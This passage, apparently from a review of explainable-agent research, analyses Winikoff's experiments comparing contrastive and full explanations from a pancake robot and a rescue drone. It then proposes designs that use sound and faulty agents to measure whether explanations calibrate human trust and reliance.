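Contrastive explanations may only damage trust less than full ones do, so the experiment does not show that they build trust. It also does not show that explanations have no effect, because a study with 35 people in each group has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

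The results for single scenarios varied:

| Action | Explanation people preferred | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes ingredients from the cupboard. | contrastive | more confidence in the action with contrastive than with full |
| The robot mixes the batter by hand. | contrastive | more confidence, and higher self-rated understanding, with contrastive than with full |
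| The robot flips the pancake with a spatula. | full | more confidence with none than with full |
| The drone flies towards a charging station. | full | more confidence with none than with full |
| The drone hands over supplies. | no clear preference | none |
| The drone flies towards the depot. | opinions split | none |

The result for understanding is weak. It appeared in only one of six scenarios, with p = 0.04, and six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about a fifth of the time. Winikoff also found no differences in how people rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

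The questions behind the third and fourth rows measure different things. People preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, yet those who had received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had received none. People who compare two explanations may prefer the more informative one, but those who read only that one may find in it a reason to doubt the decision.

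The full explanations contained confusing statements that might make a careful reader trust the drone less. In two scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but its full explanation referred to guiding the first responder. In the charging scenario, the drone had accepted a request to guide a responder and then explained that it had received no new requests. The contrastive versions left these statements out, so some of their advantage may come from the omission rather than from answering the right question.

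The full explanations were also close to raw lists of factors. The robot gave five reasons for taking ingredients from the cupboard, including that it had not collected the ingredients and that it had not collected everything it needed. None of the explanations in the six scenarios contained a valuing, the element people had liked most in the earlier surveys. The experiment compared longer and shorter lists of beliefs and goals, so it can't show how people would react to an explanation that also gave the agent's preferences.

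Most of the actions were also unsurprising. Few people would ask why a robot making pancakes has taken flour from the cupboard. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the more surprised people were, the more they wanted an explanation, so explanations might have compared better with silence if the robot had done something odd. The study about SAM began with a surprise, but all its groups received explanations.

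### What happens when the foil is wrong

In the pancake-flipping scenario, the contrastive answer cited only the spatula, because the assumed alternative was tossing the pancake in the air. The median response was 2 on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a strong preference for the full explanation and 5 a strong preference for the contrastive one.

The participants read what the robot did and then received an answer to somebody else's question about tossing pancakes. The answer probably seemed silly to anyone who wondered why the robot didn't let the pancake cook for another minute, since having a spatula is no reason to flip a pancake that is still raw.

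Winikoff offers the wrong foil as a plausible explanation only for this scenario, but it may also apply to the charging scenario. There, the drone explained that it was flying towards the charging station rather than charging because it hadn't reached the station yet. This is true, but people probably wanted to know why it was going to charge at all when a responder was waiting for it. The full answer at least mentioned the low battery, and the median preference was again 2.

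The contrastive answer to why the robot mixed by hand was that it had no mixer. Almost anyone who asks that question has a mixer in mind, so the assumed foil was probably right, and people preferred this short answer, with a median of 4.

This pattern supports giving contrastive explanations when the explainer knows the foil, but the three scenarios differ in too many other ways to establish this. A direct test would let participants type their own "why X rather than F?" question. Half would get an answer to that question, and the other half would get an answer of similar length about a different foil. If addressing the participant's own foil matters, the first group should prefer its answers and better predict when the agent would choose F.

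Such predictions would be useful because the explanations people prefer are not always the most effective ones. Winikoff notes that Amitai and colleagues (2024) also found this in their work with agents trained by trial and error.

### Telling more trust from better-placed trust

Winikoff's two systems always did the right thing, so higher trust in them was a step in the right direction. But a persuasive explanation with no useful content could have had the same effect. To distinguish the two, researchers also need agents that deserve less trust. Suppose an experiment produced these invented ratings out of 5:

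| Explanation | Sound robot | Faulty robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Persuasive but empty | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Informative | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

A study that used only the sound robot would find that both explanations raised trust by half a point. The faulty robot shows that one of them helped people and the other misled them. If T is the average trust rating, the benefit of an explanation is

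[T(sound, explained) − T(faulty, explained)] − [T(sound, unexplained) − T(faulty, unexplained)].

Raising trust in both robots by the same amount leaves this number at zero.

The intended version of the simulated firefighter and the faulty version, which has its plans in the wrong order, would make a good test. When there is a victim, a fire and a danger of explosion, both put out the fire first, but the intended version cites the danger of explosion, while the faulty one cites only the fire.

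The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Each participant watches one of the two firefighters put out the fire in this situation. Half of them receive the explanation, and half don't.
2. They predict what he will do next time, when there is a victim and an ordinary fire. The intended firefighter will save the victim, and the faulty one will leave her and put out the fire.
3. They rate their trust in him.
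4. They watch him handle new incidents and decide each time whether to let him continue or step in, losing points for every wrong decision.

Without an explanation, participants can't tell the two firefighters apart in the first step, because the behaviour they have seen is the same for both. If only the participants given explanations predict correctly for both versions, they must have learned the difference from the explanations. The test is also reasonably hard, because a listener can accept "Because there was a fire" as a good reason without noticing that it omits the danger of explosion.

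The last step measures reliance instead of opinion. Suppose people allow a share a of the agent's correct actions and a share b of its wrong ones. An explanation improves their judgement if it increases a − b. If a and b rise or fall by the same amount, the explanation has only made people more trusting or more suspicious. This measure would also have helped with the diabetes app, where nobody recorded whether a suggestion was worth following.

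The researchers should also include a fault that can't show up in the explanation. A household robot with a worn gripper has the same beliefs and goals as one with a good gripper, so it explains its trip to the dishwasher in the same words. If hearing this makes people more willing to let it carry their best glasses, they have taken a good explanation of its reasons as evidence that its gripper works well.

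Some studies have included parts of this design. The rover study by Zakershahrak and colleagues contained faulty actions, but it excluded people for missing them, and these were the people whose trust was most clearly misplaced. Karvonen and colleagues tested predictions, but for language models rather than BDI agents. Winikoff reports a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues (2021) in which things went wrong. People who received contrastive explanations did not understand the cars significantly better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This is encouraging because people's judgments of accountability can be wrong, unlike their ratings of how much they trust a car.

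Harbers and colleagues proposed a similar step for their block game in 2012. They suggested pairing people with a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one, to see whether explanations help people adapt to its weaknesses sooner. A player who learns that the agent has gone to fetch a red block, and then sees it deliver a green one, could start handling those two colours herself. Explanations might then reduce completion time in a way they couldn't with an agent that made no such mistakes.

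Most of the surveys used written scenarios, which are cheap and let researchers vary only the explanation. But as Kopecka and colleagues acknowledge, their participants couldn't watch the robot and interpret its actions in context. Participants also risk nothing by trusting a robot they only read about. Awarding points for good decisions would partly address this, and repeated sessions would show whether people still listen to explanations after the first few.

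Comparing sound and faulty agents takes more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, a study needs about 64 people in each. The benefit defined above is a difference between two differences, so measuring it takes four groups, with twice as many people in each to detect an effect of the same size. That comes to about 512 people in total, the number that Kopecka and colleagues recruited for their online survey.
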